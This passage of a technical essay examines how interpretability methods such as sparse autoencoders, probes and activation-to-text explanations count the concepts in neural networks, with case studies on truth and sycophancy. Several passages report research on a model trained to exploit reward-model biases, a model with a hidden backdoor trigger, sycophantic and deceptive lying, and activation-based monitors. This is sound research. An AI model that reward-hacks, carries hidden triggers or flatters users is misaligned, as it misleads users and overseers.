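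People also use disjunctive concepts without trouble when something depends on them. Bruner, Goodnow and Austin gave the example of a strike in baseball. A pitch counts as a strike if it passes through a certain zone or if the batter swings at it and misses. These events look different, but three strikes put the batter out however they came about. "Strike" is one category because all strikes count the same under the rules, which is the consumer criterion applied to people.

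### Whether networks have human categories at all

Language models reproduce many human groupings. Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, analysed 4.7 million model judgments about which of three objects was the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects in total. Sixty-six dimensions were enough to summarise the judgments, and the objects clustered much as they do in human judgments. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Shani, Jurafsky and colleagues, used 1,049 items from 34 categories in classic psychology experiments. The models' representations grouped the items into broadly the same categories as people do, but only weakly reflected people's judgments of how typical each item was of its category.

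These comparisons concern large patterns of activity or behaviour, so they don't show whether any single unit represents a human concept. Freiesleben argues that there is little evidence that single units do. He holds that a unit representing a concept should be active when instances of the concept are present, and that removing or changing the unit should remove or change the concept's role in the network's predictions.

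On activity, he objects that network dissection counts a unit as a detector for a concept at an IoU of 0.04, and that its best examples reach only about 0.30. These scores are better than they look. If the unit and the label each cover the same number of pixels, an IoU of 0.30 means that 46% of each area overlaps, and an IoU of 0.04 means about 8%. If each covers 0.5% of pixels, chance alone would give an IoU of about 0.0025, so 0.04 shows a real association, but one far too weak to justify calling the unit a detector.

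Freiesleben has a stronger argument about removing units. In a follow-up study by Bau's group, removing units reduced the network's performance on a class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Up to 37 units in one network match the label "airplane", and Freiesleben expects that removing all of them would barely affect how well the network recognizes airplanes. If he is right, the label "airplane" describes when these units fire but not what they contribute.

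Newer work from Goodfire is more favourable to single units. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues report that neurons in language models are sparse, concisely describable and predictable. They group a neuron's firings by the small circuits it takes part in, so they base their case on what a neuron does as well as when it fires. According to a summary in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), most neurons have only one such grouping, and dropping the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's error by only 2.9%.

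In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, *Zoom In* co-author Cammarata now argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for polysemantic neurons, most famously the cat-and-car neuron. He blames architectural problems in InceptionV1's later layers and weak interpretability tools. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer become easy to interpret.

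This is good evidence against treating polysemantic neurons as inevitable, and it weakens Freiesleben's general scepticism, much of which rests on older image networks. But it doesn't settle whether a disjunctive representation is one concept or several. Tigges and colleagues, for example, describe one neuron as a Colorado neuron with a rare tornado mode, which fits both one concept with an odd extension and two concepts of unequal importance.

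### What a readout in words can hide

Some newer tools translate a network's whole internal state into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a short written explanation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards closer matches between the rebuilt activation and the original. The fully trained pairs recover 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

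The explanations have some connection to what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the explanation and edited related words to match. They then steered the model using the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited explanations. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that translating internal activity into text is proving tractable, unlike the team's earlier aim of a complete account of a model's mechanisms. Anthropic now builds production monitors on such tools, although the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

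For counting concepts, the obvious danger is that one word may cover two states, as "jade" covers two minerals. The small network shows how a good reconstruction score can hide this. Scale the difference between a and b by s again, so that h = a + b and g = s(a − b). Suppose that the explanation is "dog head" for both a and b and "nothing" for neither, and that all three inputs are equally common. The best reconstruction from "dog head" is the average of the two states, h = 1 and g = 0. The share of variance recovered is then

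1 − (2s²/3) / (2/9 + 2s²/3) = 1 / (1 + 3s²).

If s is 1, the score is only 25%, which is low enough to show that something is missing. If s is 0.1, the score is 97%, even though the text omits the difference between a and b entirely. A later layer could still multiply g by ten and respond to a and b in entirely different ways. Real explanations leave 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained, which is more than enough to include distinctions like this one.

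One phrase can also make separate states look like one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. Its training documents listed 52 such biases, including a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. At a layer just before the middle of the network, the explanations described individual quirks as examples of known reward-model biases. A sparse autoencoder at the same layer had features for individual biases but none for the general idea. At a later layer, the explanations mentioned specific biases but not what they had in common.

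The explanations helped an automated investigator find the cause of the behaviour, so the general phrase was useful, but it is weaker evidence that the biases share one internal state. The model that writes the explanations starts as a copy of the model under study, so it has learned from the same documents and could supply the phrase "reward-model bias" itself when it reads a state about chocolate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it may infer things that the activation doesn't encode. Its explanations also make many false claims about the text the model under study was reading. Claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about specific details, but the general theme is also where two different states are most likely to receive the same description, which makes it hard to count concepts from the explanations.

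The opposite problem is a state that no word covers. Free text can use a phrase for vertical rails, which lack a label, but a distinction that people don't draw is harder to express. The writing model could in principle develop a private code for it, but the researchers found little sign of one, since rewording the explanations or translating them into French reduced the quality of the reconstruction only slightly. Readers can therefore take the words in their ordinary sense, but whatever ordinary words can't express is probably missing from the explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour may be unable to state the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

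Filtering can add to the problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a tool that converts a model's intermediate activations into a list of words. The new version gives less weight to groups of activations that produce poor readouts and removes words that seem spurious, which makes the lists more useful and reveals more of the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. But a concept that people lack might well appear as an odd assortment of words, and a filter like this could remove those words as noise.

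## The view that the count depends on the purpose

To get a count from any of the four criteria, an analyst must first choose the consumers, the outputs to check after a swap, the training signal, or the vocabulary that counts as human, depending on the criterion. A pluralist concludes that there is no single correct count. On this view, the dog-head unit is one concept for someone explaining why the network labels a photograph "beagle", and two for someone predicting what will fail if the left-facing pathway breaks.

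*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* defends this kind of pluralism against what it calls the assumption of the One True Decomposition. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without having to decide which level is the real one. The firing of a nerve cell can be a single step in one explanation and a mechanism of opening and closing ion channels in another. The paper recommends judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, and suggests that different divisions will suit different goals.

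The analogy makes pluralism plausible, but networks, unlike organisms, might have one natural set of parts. Many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would find this set, so their results are the best evidence for or against pluralism.

### How a sparse autoencoder produces its list

An encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of m feature activations, f, and a decoder adds up the features to rebuild x:

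f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c)

x̂ = W_d f + b

Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, scaled to length 1. Training adjusts the weights W_e and W_d and the offsets b and c to minimise

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x. The second penalises activity, so the autoencoder learns to represent each x with few features. The researcher chooses the penalty λ and the list length m.

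Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this to a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. They had first tried to train networks whose neurons each had one meaning, but came to think this couldn't work. Suppose a network has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must predict the next word in exactly one of four equally likely cases, A to D, each with a different correct word. If the neuron fires only for A, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for "A or B", the average loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the disjunctive neuron, even without superposition.

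"Towards Monosemanticity" decomposed a trained network into lists of 512 to 131,072 features. The list of 512 had one feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The list of 4,096 had three base64 features, one responding mainly to letters, one to digits, and one to strings that encode readable text. The list of 16,384 had many more base64 features. Replacing one feature with several narrower ones in a longer list is called feature splitting.

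The division between letters and digits matches a difference in how the model predicts the next token. Its tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into one token, so a token made of digits is never followed by another. The digit feature therefore gives much less support to digits as the next token. The two features count as one concept for identifying base64 and as two for predicting the next token, as a pluralist would expect.

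Bricken and colleagues instead conjectured that an unlimited list would contain an ideal set of "true features", and that shorter lists summarise that set. But they also noticed that features could merge as well as split from one list size to the next, which made the refinement messier than a branching tree.

### What the sparsity term does to the count

The penalty on activity can change the list even when nothing in the network justifies the change. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A list of six features, one for each colour and each shape, covers every combination, but a blue square activates two of them. If the list instead has nine features, one for each combination, a blue square activates only one. If "blue" and "square" lie at right angles,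 each with activation 1, the longer list reduces the penalty from 2λ to √2λ (about 1.41λ) with no loss of accuracy. The longer list has no entry for "blue", although the network still represents blue as before.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, built a toy case in which one feature implies another. A general feature occurs 25% of the time, and a narrow one occurs 5% of the time, always together with the general one. The accurate solution activates both features on the narrow cases, for an average penalty of 0.25λ + 0.05λ = 0.30λ. The autoencoder instead combined both directions in the narrow feature and kept the general feature silent whenever the narrow one fired, which lowers the penalty to 0.20λ + 0.05 × 1.41λ, or about 0.27λ. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

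Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in an autoencoder for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One feature looked like a detector for words that start with S, and scored 0.81 on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses (1 is perfect). It did not fire on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" fired instead, and deleting that feature damaged the model's ability to give the word's first letter. Deleting only the part of it that did not point along the "starts with S" direction had no significant effect. The model therefore used one direction for the first letter of "short" and of other S words, while the autoencoder's list of features made "short" an exception. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested.

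Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) doubt that the general feature was ever "starts with S". In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, they describe the S feature in another Gemma autoencoder as roughly "S near the start". When a letter's feature missed some of its words, the features that fired instead were almost never narrower versions of it. In 99.99% of cases, each feature had triggers that the other lacked. If they are right, some absorption is just overlap between categories that people don't use. Either way, nobody can tell from the list how many concepts the network has.

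### The search for canonical units

Leask and colleagues tested whether a single correct list of units exists. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, they used stitching, which moves features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If adding a feature reduces the error in rebuilding activations, the smaller autoencoder was missing something. If it increases the error, the smaller autoencoder already represented the same information, which is now counted twice. Testing every combination would have taken too long, so for GPT-2 Small they classed a feature as new if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller autoencoder. By that rule, 657 of the 1,536 features in one autoencoder were new compared with an autoencoder of 768 features. One of them responded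 to "make sure". On text where it was active, the smaller autoencoder's error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger one's rose only from 2.23 to 2.52.

Leask and colleagues tested whether features are atomic by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It rewrote each of the 49,152 directions as a combination of about four parts from a list of 2,304. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing.

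The stitching result is strong evidence that small lists leave things out, but the evidence against atomic features is weaker. The parts recovered only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the missing 45% may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. Researchers can also describe a direction as a sum of parts even if the network never uses those parts separately. Leask and colleagues say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits the task, though they have no way to predict which size that will be.

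### Counting in bits

Brevity might give the right number if neither sparsity nor accuracy does. *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (Anthropic, 2023) suggested defining features as the simplest factorization of the activations, the one that takes the least information to write down. A longer list of features takes more information to store, but each input needs fewer entries from it. In artificial data with a known number of features, the best trade-off between information and error came at the true number. The update left open whether the same would hold for real data.

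Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) developed the idea in *Interpretability as Compression*. Describing an input that activates L features from a list of m takes at most about L(B + log₂ m) bits, where B is the number of bits needed to record each activation. A typical GPT-2 autoencoder, with 65 of 25,000 features active and 7 bits per activation, needs 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations would take 5,376 bits, and using a list with a separate entry for every possible text of 128 tokens would take about 2,006. (Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 for this last case, apparently because they multiplied two terms that their formula adds.) The shortest description therefore comes from a list of intermediate length.

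The same approach gives a rule for deciding when a pair of features deserves an entry of its own. If a feature is present with probability p, reporting whether it is there costs on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

Suppose 10% of a set of school essays mention Romeo, 10% mention Juliet, and 9% mention both. Photosynthesis also appears in 10% of the essays, but just 0.1% mention both photosynthesis and Romeo. For either pair of topics, we can use one entry per topic, or three entries for the first topic alone, the second alone, and both together.

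| Pair | Two separate entries | Three entries, one for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Romeo and Juliet | 0.938 bits | 0.598 bits |
| Romeo and photosynthesis | 0.938 bits | 0.943 bits |

Under the rule, Romeo and Juliet share one entry and Romeo and photosynthesis get separate entries, though the margin for separating them is only 0.005 bits. A sparsity penalty that counts active entries would favour a joint entry in both cases.

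This rule is about "A and B", but a disjunctive representation is about "A or B", where A and B may never occur together. For these representations we can adapt another formula from Ayonrinde and colleagues, which they use for animals and birds. Suppose that 5% of image patches show a dog head facing left and 5% show one facing right. Two separate entries take 2H(0.05), or 0.573 bits. Reporting "dog head" first, and the direction only when there is one, takes H(0.1) + 0.1 × H(0.5), or 0.569 bits. Reporting "dog head" without the direction takes 0.469 bits. The figures would be the same for cat faces and car fronts at the same frequencies, so we cannot distinguish the dog-head unit from neuron 4e:55 by brevity alone.

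Most of the saving comes from leaving out the distinction, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much error the researcher tolerates and where. Description length therefore gives a best count only after the researcher has said what the description is for. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow the tolerance to apply either to the reconstructed activations or to the model's later predictions. In the small network from the first section, a tolerance on the outputs lets us leave out the difference between a and b in the merged version but not in the separated one, which agrees with the consumer criterion. Under a strict tolerance on the hidden activations, the description must include the difference in both versions.

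### Whether "concept" names one kind of thing

The philosopher Edouard Machery raised a more general doubt in *Doing without Concepts* (2009). Psychologists have treated a concept as a summary of typical features, a store of remembered examples, or a small theory of how a category works. Machery argues people have all three for most categories. Someone may have a picture of a typical dog, memories of particular dogs, and beliefs about why dogs behave as they do. He thinks these bodies of knowledge have so little in common that "concept" does not name a scientific kind, and that psychologists should stop using the word.

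If he is right, asking how many concepts of dogs a person has is like asking how many things are on a desk, which has no answer until we know whether a pen and its cap count separately. The same could be true of networks, where "concept" might refer to a direction, a cluster of activations or a pattern of use.

One reply is that concepts form a functional kind. Clocks can run on springs, pendulums or quartz crystals, but we still have good reason to group them. Daniel Weiskopf accepts that there are several types of concept but denies that this is a reason to give up the category. Kim's argument about jade limits this reply, since generalisations about the function may hold for every type while those about the mechanism do not.

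Machery's conclusion that concepts are not a natural kind also does not prevent us from counting them. "Weed" is not a botanical kind, but once a gardener has decided what to grow, a flower bed contains a definite number of weeds, which the gardener can count correctly or incorrectly.

### Counts that stay the same

Critics of pluralism can point to counts that barely change when the method does. The neuron-splitting study by O'Mahony and colleagues is a small early example. Their method repeatedly joins the two most similar groups of images that excite a neuron, and stops when the remaining groups are further apart than a chosen threshold. For neuron 35, any threshold from about 16 to 28 gives two groups, one of apples and one of sports scenes, while a threshold of 15 gives three. A count that holds over such a wide range probably reflects a real gap in the data, though a pluralist will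 point to the change at 15.

However, stability has to come from the data rather than from limits on the search. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, replace the threshold with a score for how well separated the groups are, and choose the number of groups with the best score. But they consider only two to five groups, so the method cannot find six. PRISM has a similar limit, since it always gives five descriptions.

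*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) makes the most ambitious case for a single correct list. It assumes that every activation is exactly a sum of at most K features from some list, that one can recover those features from the activation, and that the inputs include a rich enough variety of every combination of K features. It then proves that no other list can describe the activations exactly with fewer than K features per input, and that any shorter list must sometimes use at least 2K. The paper gives the example of someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree on its own, that person would need two words, "sidewalktree" and "no sidewalk", instead of one.

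The theory predicts that larger autoencoders should keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two text-embedding models, with lists of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in lists of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger list. Some general features disappeared as the list grew, as in ordinary feature splitting, but came back when it grew further. When autoencoders were trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of their features matched, compared with at most 15% for a standard method without sparsity.

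This is the best evidence so far against the idea that longer lists just divide everything more finely. But it leaves about 30% of the features without a match at every larger size, and the researcher still has to choose a suitable sparsity. Even a unique list would not settle how many concepts there are. By the theorem, the two features in the small network are a and b, because each input then needs only one. This result depends only on the hidden activations, so it is the same in all three versions, including the merged one.

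A ReLU neuron fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it can respond to all the cases of a concept and nothing else only if a flat boundary separates them from everything else. Zhang and colleagues prove that such a boundary exists exactly when the convex hull of the cases and the convex hull of everything else share no point, even on their edges. (The convex hull of a set of points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.) Several neurons that must all fire together can isolate a concept as long as its hull contains none of the other points, even if the two hulls overlap. In one artificial data set, a single neuron reached an F1 score of 0.41 on a concept surrounded by others, and seven together reached 0.89.

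This condition can rule out some groupings. In the small network, a lies at (1, 1), b at (1, −1) and "neither" at (0, 0). A single neuron can separate "a or b" from "neither", because the line from a to b misses the origin. If a fourth kind of input lay at (1, 0), halfway between a and b, no neuron or combination of neurons could respond to "a or b" without also responding to it. But with only the original three inputs, a single neuron could also pick out a alone or b alone. The geometry determines which concepts a unit could represent, and usually allows several counts. Zhang and colleagues point out that their theorems don't establish whether training will produce such neurons.

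### Relative to a purpose, but not arbitrary

A count can depend on a purpose and still be right or wrong, just as the partly merged network has a definite count for each output. Giving a different number for a named output is a merging or splitting error. Chanin and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an autoencoder had one feature for words that begin with a capital L and another for words that begin with a lowercase l. They think whether one feature or two is more useful may depend on the context. Identifying a word's first letter takes one feature, or two if capitalization also matters.

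A count is arbitrary if it changes while the purpose stays the same. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the same autoencoder trained twice on the same model and data may give different concepts. Two researchers who want to know the same thing could therefore get different lists by chance. The paper also notes that autoencoders often list a direction and its opposite as two features. Most autoencoders do not allow negative activations, and one that did could cover both with a single entry. Nobody's purpose has changed in these cases, so pluralism does not explain them, or the lack of an answer on "short". They are flaws in the tool and are not evidence that there is no correct count. The base64 example supports pluralism much better, because the coarse and fine counts each answer a real question about the model.

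Some purposes, such as "understanding the network", are also so vague that they are compatible with almost any count. "Predicting this output to within 1%" is specific enough to narrow the count. Stating the purpose before looking at the features helps, because afterwards it is easy to think of one that fits whatever the autoencoder found.

Several purposes need not conflict. If we can specify exactly which distinctions each purpose requires, we can separate two cases whenever at least one purpose requires it and leave the rest together. This produces a unique coarsest grouping that serves every purpose. However, as with adding consumers, separating two cases can hide a rule that covers both for one of the purposes.

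## Whether the tests agree on truth, sycophancy and refusal

The small network shows that the criteria can disagree, but not how often they do in practice. Truth, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and refusal are good cases for comparing the criteria because each has one everyday name but takes many forms. Researchers have looked for all three inside language models. Most of their evidence comes from two measurements that are not part of any of the four criteria: whether a probe for one kind of case works on another kind, and the angle between the directions for the two kinds.

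### Probe transfer and angles

A researcher tests transfer by training a probe on one kind of case and applying it unchanged to another. If a probe trained on true and false statements about cities also works on statements about chemistry, the activations for the two subjects must have something in common. The usual score is AUROC, here the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe gets every comparison backwards.

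A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, so its weights form a direction. Researchers compare two such directions, u and v, by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The cosine is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

We can calculate both measurements for the small network, where h = a + b and g = s(a − b). Subtracting the average state for "neither" from the average state for a gives the simplest direction for a, (1, s). The same subtraction for b gives (1, −s).

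| s | Cosine between the directions | Score that the a-probe gives b ("neither" scores 0) | AUROC of the a-probe on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −3 | 0 |

In every row, a probe trained on a-cases and b-cases together could classify every case correctly using h. Failed transfer therefore shows only that training on one kind of case did not find a shared direction, not that there isn't one.

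The cosine equals (1 − s²)/(1 + s²). When a training step on *a* changes the response to *a*, it changes the response to *b* by this same fraction of that amount. Probe directions may therefore predict fairly well how far the effects of further training would spread. But they depend only on the hidden states, which are the same in all three versions, so they can't be used to tell what the network does now.

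Angles also depend on how the researcher calculates the directions. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical errors by language models, reports cosines of 0.23 to 0.54 for trained probes and 0.82 for directions calculated from differences in averages. The two methods sorted the errors into three types about equally well (51.2% and 51.5% correct, where chance is about a third).

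Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared what a truth probe responds to with what the model uses. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and split its activations into sparse autoencoder features. They then ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe, and again by how strongly small changes in each feature affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

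Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped about 6%, and removing random features flipped about 1%. This is good evidence that a probe can rely largely on features that matter little to the answer, but weaker evidence that the shared features represent truth. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, so the shared features may simply make the model more likely to answer "True".

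### Truth

The broadest comparison of kinds of truth comes from Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical ("If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
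- ethical, about whether an action is wrong

They also built two sets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a supposed expert had stated a different answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the expert's answer. For "expectation-inverted" lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement then breaks the pretence, so they labelled it as the lie.

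In Llama 3.3 70B, probes trained on any of the five types worked well on the others but scored only about 0.55 on both sets of lies. A single probe trained on all the data did well on every type and both sets of lies, much as a probe for h does in the small network.

The five types look like one concept by probe transfer, and sycophantic lying looks like another. The expectation-inverted result is harder to interpret because its labels reverse the literal truth. A probe should score close to 0 on it if it tracked only literal truth, and close to 1 if it tracked honesty as the researchers define it, but the actual score was near 0.55. People might also reasonably deny that a true statement made during a pretence is a lie.

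The joint probe's success also doesn't show that the model has a general representation of truth, because one probe may work everywhere by taking a weighted sum of several separate signals. In the separated version of the small network, h detects both a and b, but neither output depends on h alone. Ying and colleagues similarly suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones.

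Ying and colleagues looked for the specific directions by removing the general ones. After finding a direction that worked across all the data, they deleted it from the activations, trained another probe, and repeated the process. The first five directions were at right angles to one another, and each worked well across all the domains. If every direction were a concept, the model would have at least five concepts of truth in general, so the number of usable directions is a poor guide to the number of concepts. After they also deleted directions shared by only some domains, the remaining ones each worked well in a single domain and close to chance elsewhere.

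#### Why the weighted angle predicts transfer so well

Ordinary cosines explained 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.56). Ying and colleagues got 98% with a version that gives more weight to directions in which the activations vary more:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) × √(vᵀΣv)).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Suppose the activations have two independent coordinates, with variances of 1 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they seem almost opposite. The weighted cosine is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09), or about 0.83, because the coordinate on which their weights have opposite signs hardly varies.

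This is a real improvement, and it undermines claims that two kinds of truth are separate just because their probes have a low ordinary cosine. But the close fit is less surprising than it looks. Since uᵀΣv is the covariance between the two probes' scores, the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores on the test data. A probe trained on the test domain separates true from false there almost perfectly, so another probe whose scores correlate with it will tend to do well too. The result is informative about when two probes agree, but it doesn't show whether the model uses what they detect.

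To test whether the model uses these directions, Ying and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured its preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. Steering along the directions specific to one domain increased the log-probability gap by 0.05 on average, while steering along the general direction reduced it by 0.07. The odds of the correct answer therefore rose by about 5% or fell by about 7%. This is only weak evidence against a general truth direction that controls answers, because the effects are small and a test made up of factual questions favours directions found from factual statements. The direction specific to sycophancy reduced the gap even more than the general one.

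They also compared models before and after post-training, the training that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. Probes trained on four of the truth types (all but the ethical one) scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of the 8B and 70B Llama models, but only 0.59 and 0.62 in the chat versions. The Qwen models showed a similar pattern, but only with more tightly constrained probes. Post-training may have separated sycophantic lying from other falsehoods because it rewards the two differently, as the training criterion would predict, but nobody has compared the training signals.

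#### Layers, difficulty and instructions

Even for plain statements, the answer depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. Between layers 4 and 10, though, they got negated sentences ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") almost entirely backwards. They were presumably detecting something like whether the city and country belong together, which would make the plain sentence true and the negated one false. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

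The difficulty of the statements also mattered. A probe trained on statements that count how many of two cities are in a given country scored 0.57 on statements that list five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the information was present but the first probe did not detect it. For calculations with several steps, even probes trained on the same task did poorly, which may just mean that the model had not worked out the answer and there was no judgement to detect.

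Putting "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the directions, and for simple facts the new directions were almost perpendicular to the original ones. This did not always hurt transfer. Probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred only weakly to simple facts without the question, but scored 0.96 with it. Asking for a judgement may lead the model to process cases in the same way that it would otherwise process separately. Poulis and colleagues did not examine the models' answers, so they couldn't show whether the models use any of these directions.

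*Probing the Geometry of Truth*, an earlier paper by Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), suggests that more capable models represent truth more consistently. Bao and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes transferred on none of the topics in Llama 2 7B, on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and on all six in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Probes trained on plain statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", and on quiz questions. Using a probe to select answers from Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%.

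The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Bao and colleagues counted any score above 0.5 as successful transfer, so the 0.57 on counting would be a success by their standard. They also studied the 8B models at layers 12 and 13. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 12, a direction specific to plain sentences and a direction for truth in general were about equally strong, and that the general one dominated in later layers. Some of the failures in the smaller models may therefore come from the choice of layer rather than a lack of capability. The evidence favours one shared representation of truth for simple facts in the middle layers, but it doesn't extend to truths that take several steps to work out.

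### Sycophancy

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked whether sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise share an internal mechanism. Agreement is sycophantic if a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model, which normally gets such problems right, says 5 too. It is genuine if the user says 6 and the model agrees. The model might also praise the user, for example by calling them brilliant, whether or not it agrees.

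They independently varied the user's claim and whether praise was present, in arithmetic problems and eight sets of factual statements. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they used only questions that the model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without pressure. For each behaviour, they subtracted the average activation without it from the average with it. They did this in five Qwen, Llama and GPT-OSS models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters.

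In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat after layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

A single representation of agreement would produce the same angles, even though they look like one concept splitting into two. Suppose that a layer stores whether the model agrees (+1 or −1) and whether the user's claim is true (+t or −t), and nothing about sycophancy as such. If all four combinations are equally common, the direction for sycophantic agreement is (1, −t) and the direction for genuine agreement is (1, t). Their cosine is (1 − t²)/(1 + t²), the same formula as in the small network. It falls from 1 when the layer stores nothing about truth (t = 0) to 0 when truth is as prominent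 as agreement (t = 1). We therefore can't tell from the measured angles whether the model has two kinds of agreement or one kind plus a separate record of truth.

#### How selective steering was

Vennemeyer and colleagues recognised that geometry alone isn't enough, so they steered three of the models along each direction. The table gives the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Behaviour steered | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in either of the others |
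|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

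This is strong evidence that praise has a separate mechanism, but weaker evidence that the two kinds of agreement do. Before steering, the models agreed with every correct claim and almost no incorrect ones. The researchers then steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single mechanism for agreeing with the user would give the same result. Strengthening it could only add sycophantic agreement, since genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and weakening it could only remove genuine agreement.

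A second test, on common misconceptions, avoids most of this problem. Before steering, Qwen3 30B agreed with a user's misinformation (sycophantic agreement) in 49.8% of its answers and with a true claim (genuine agreement) in 6.2%. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered it by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2, which are 9% and 3% of their starting rates. Steering towards genuine agreement raised it by 2.9 points and sycophantic agreement by 0.9. The two kinds of agreement seem partly separable, although the effects are small.

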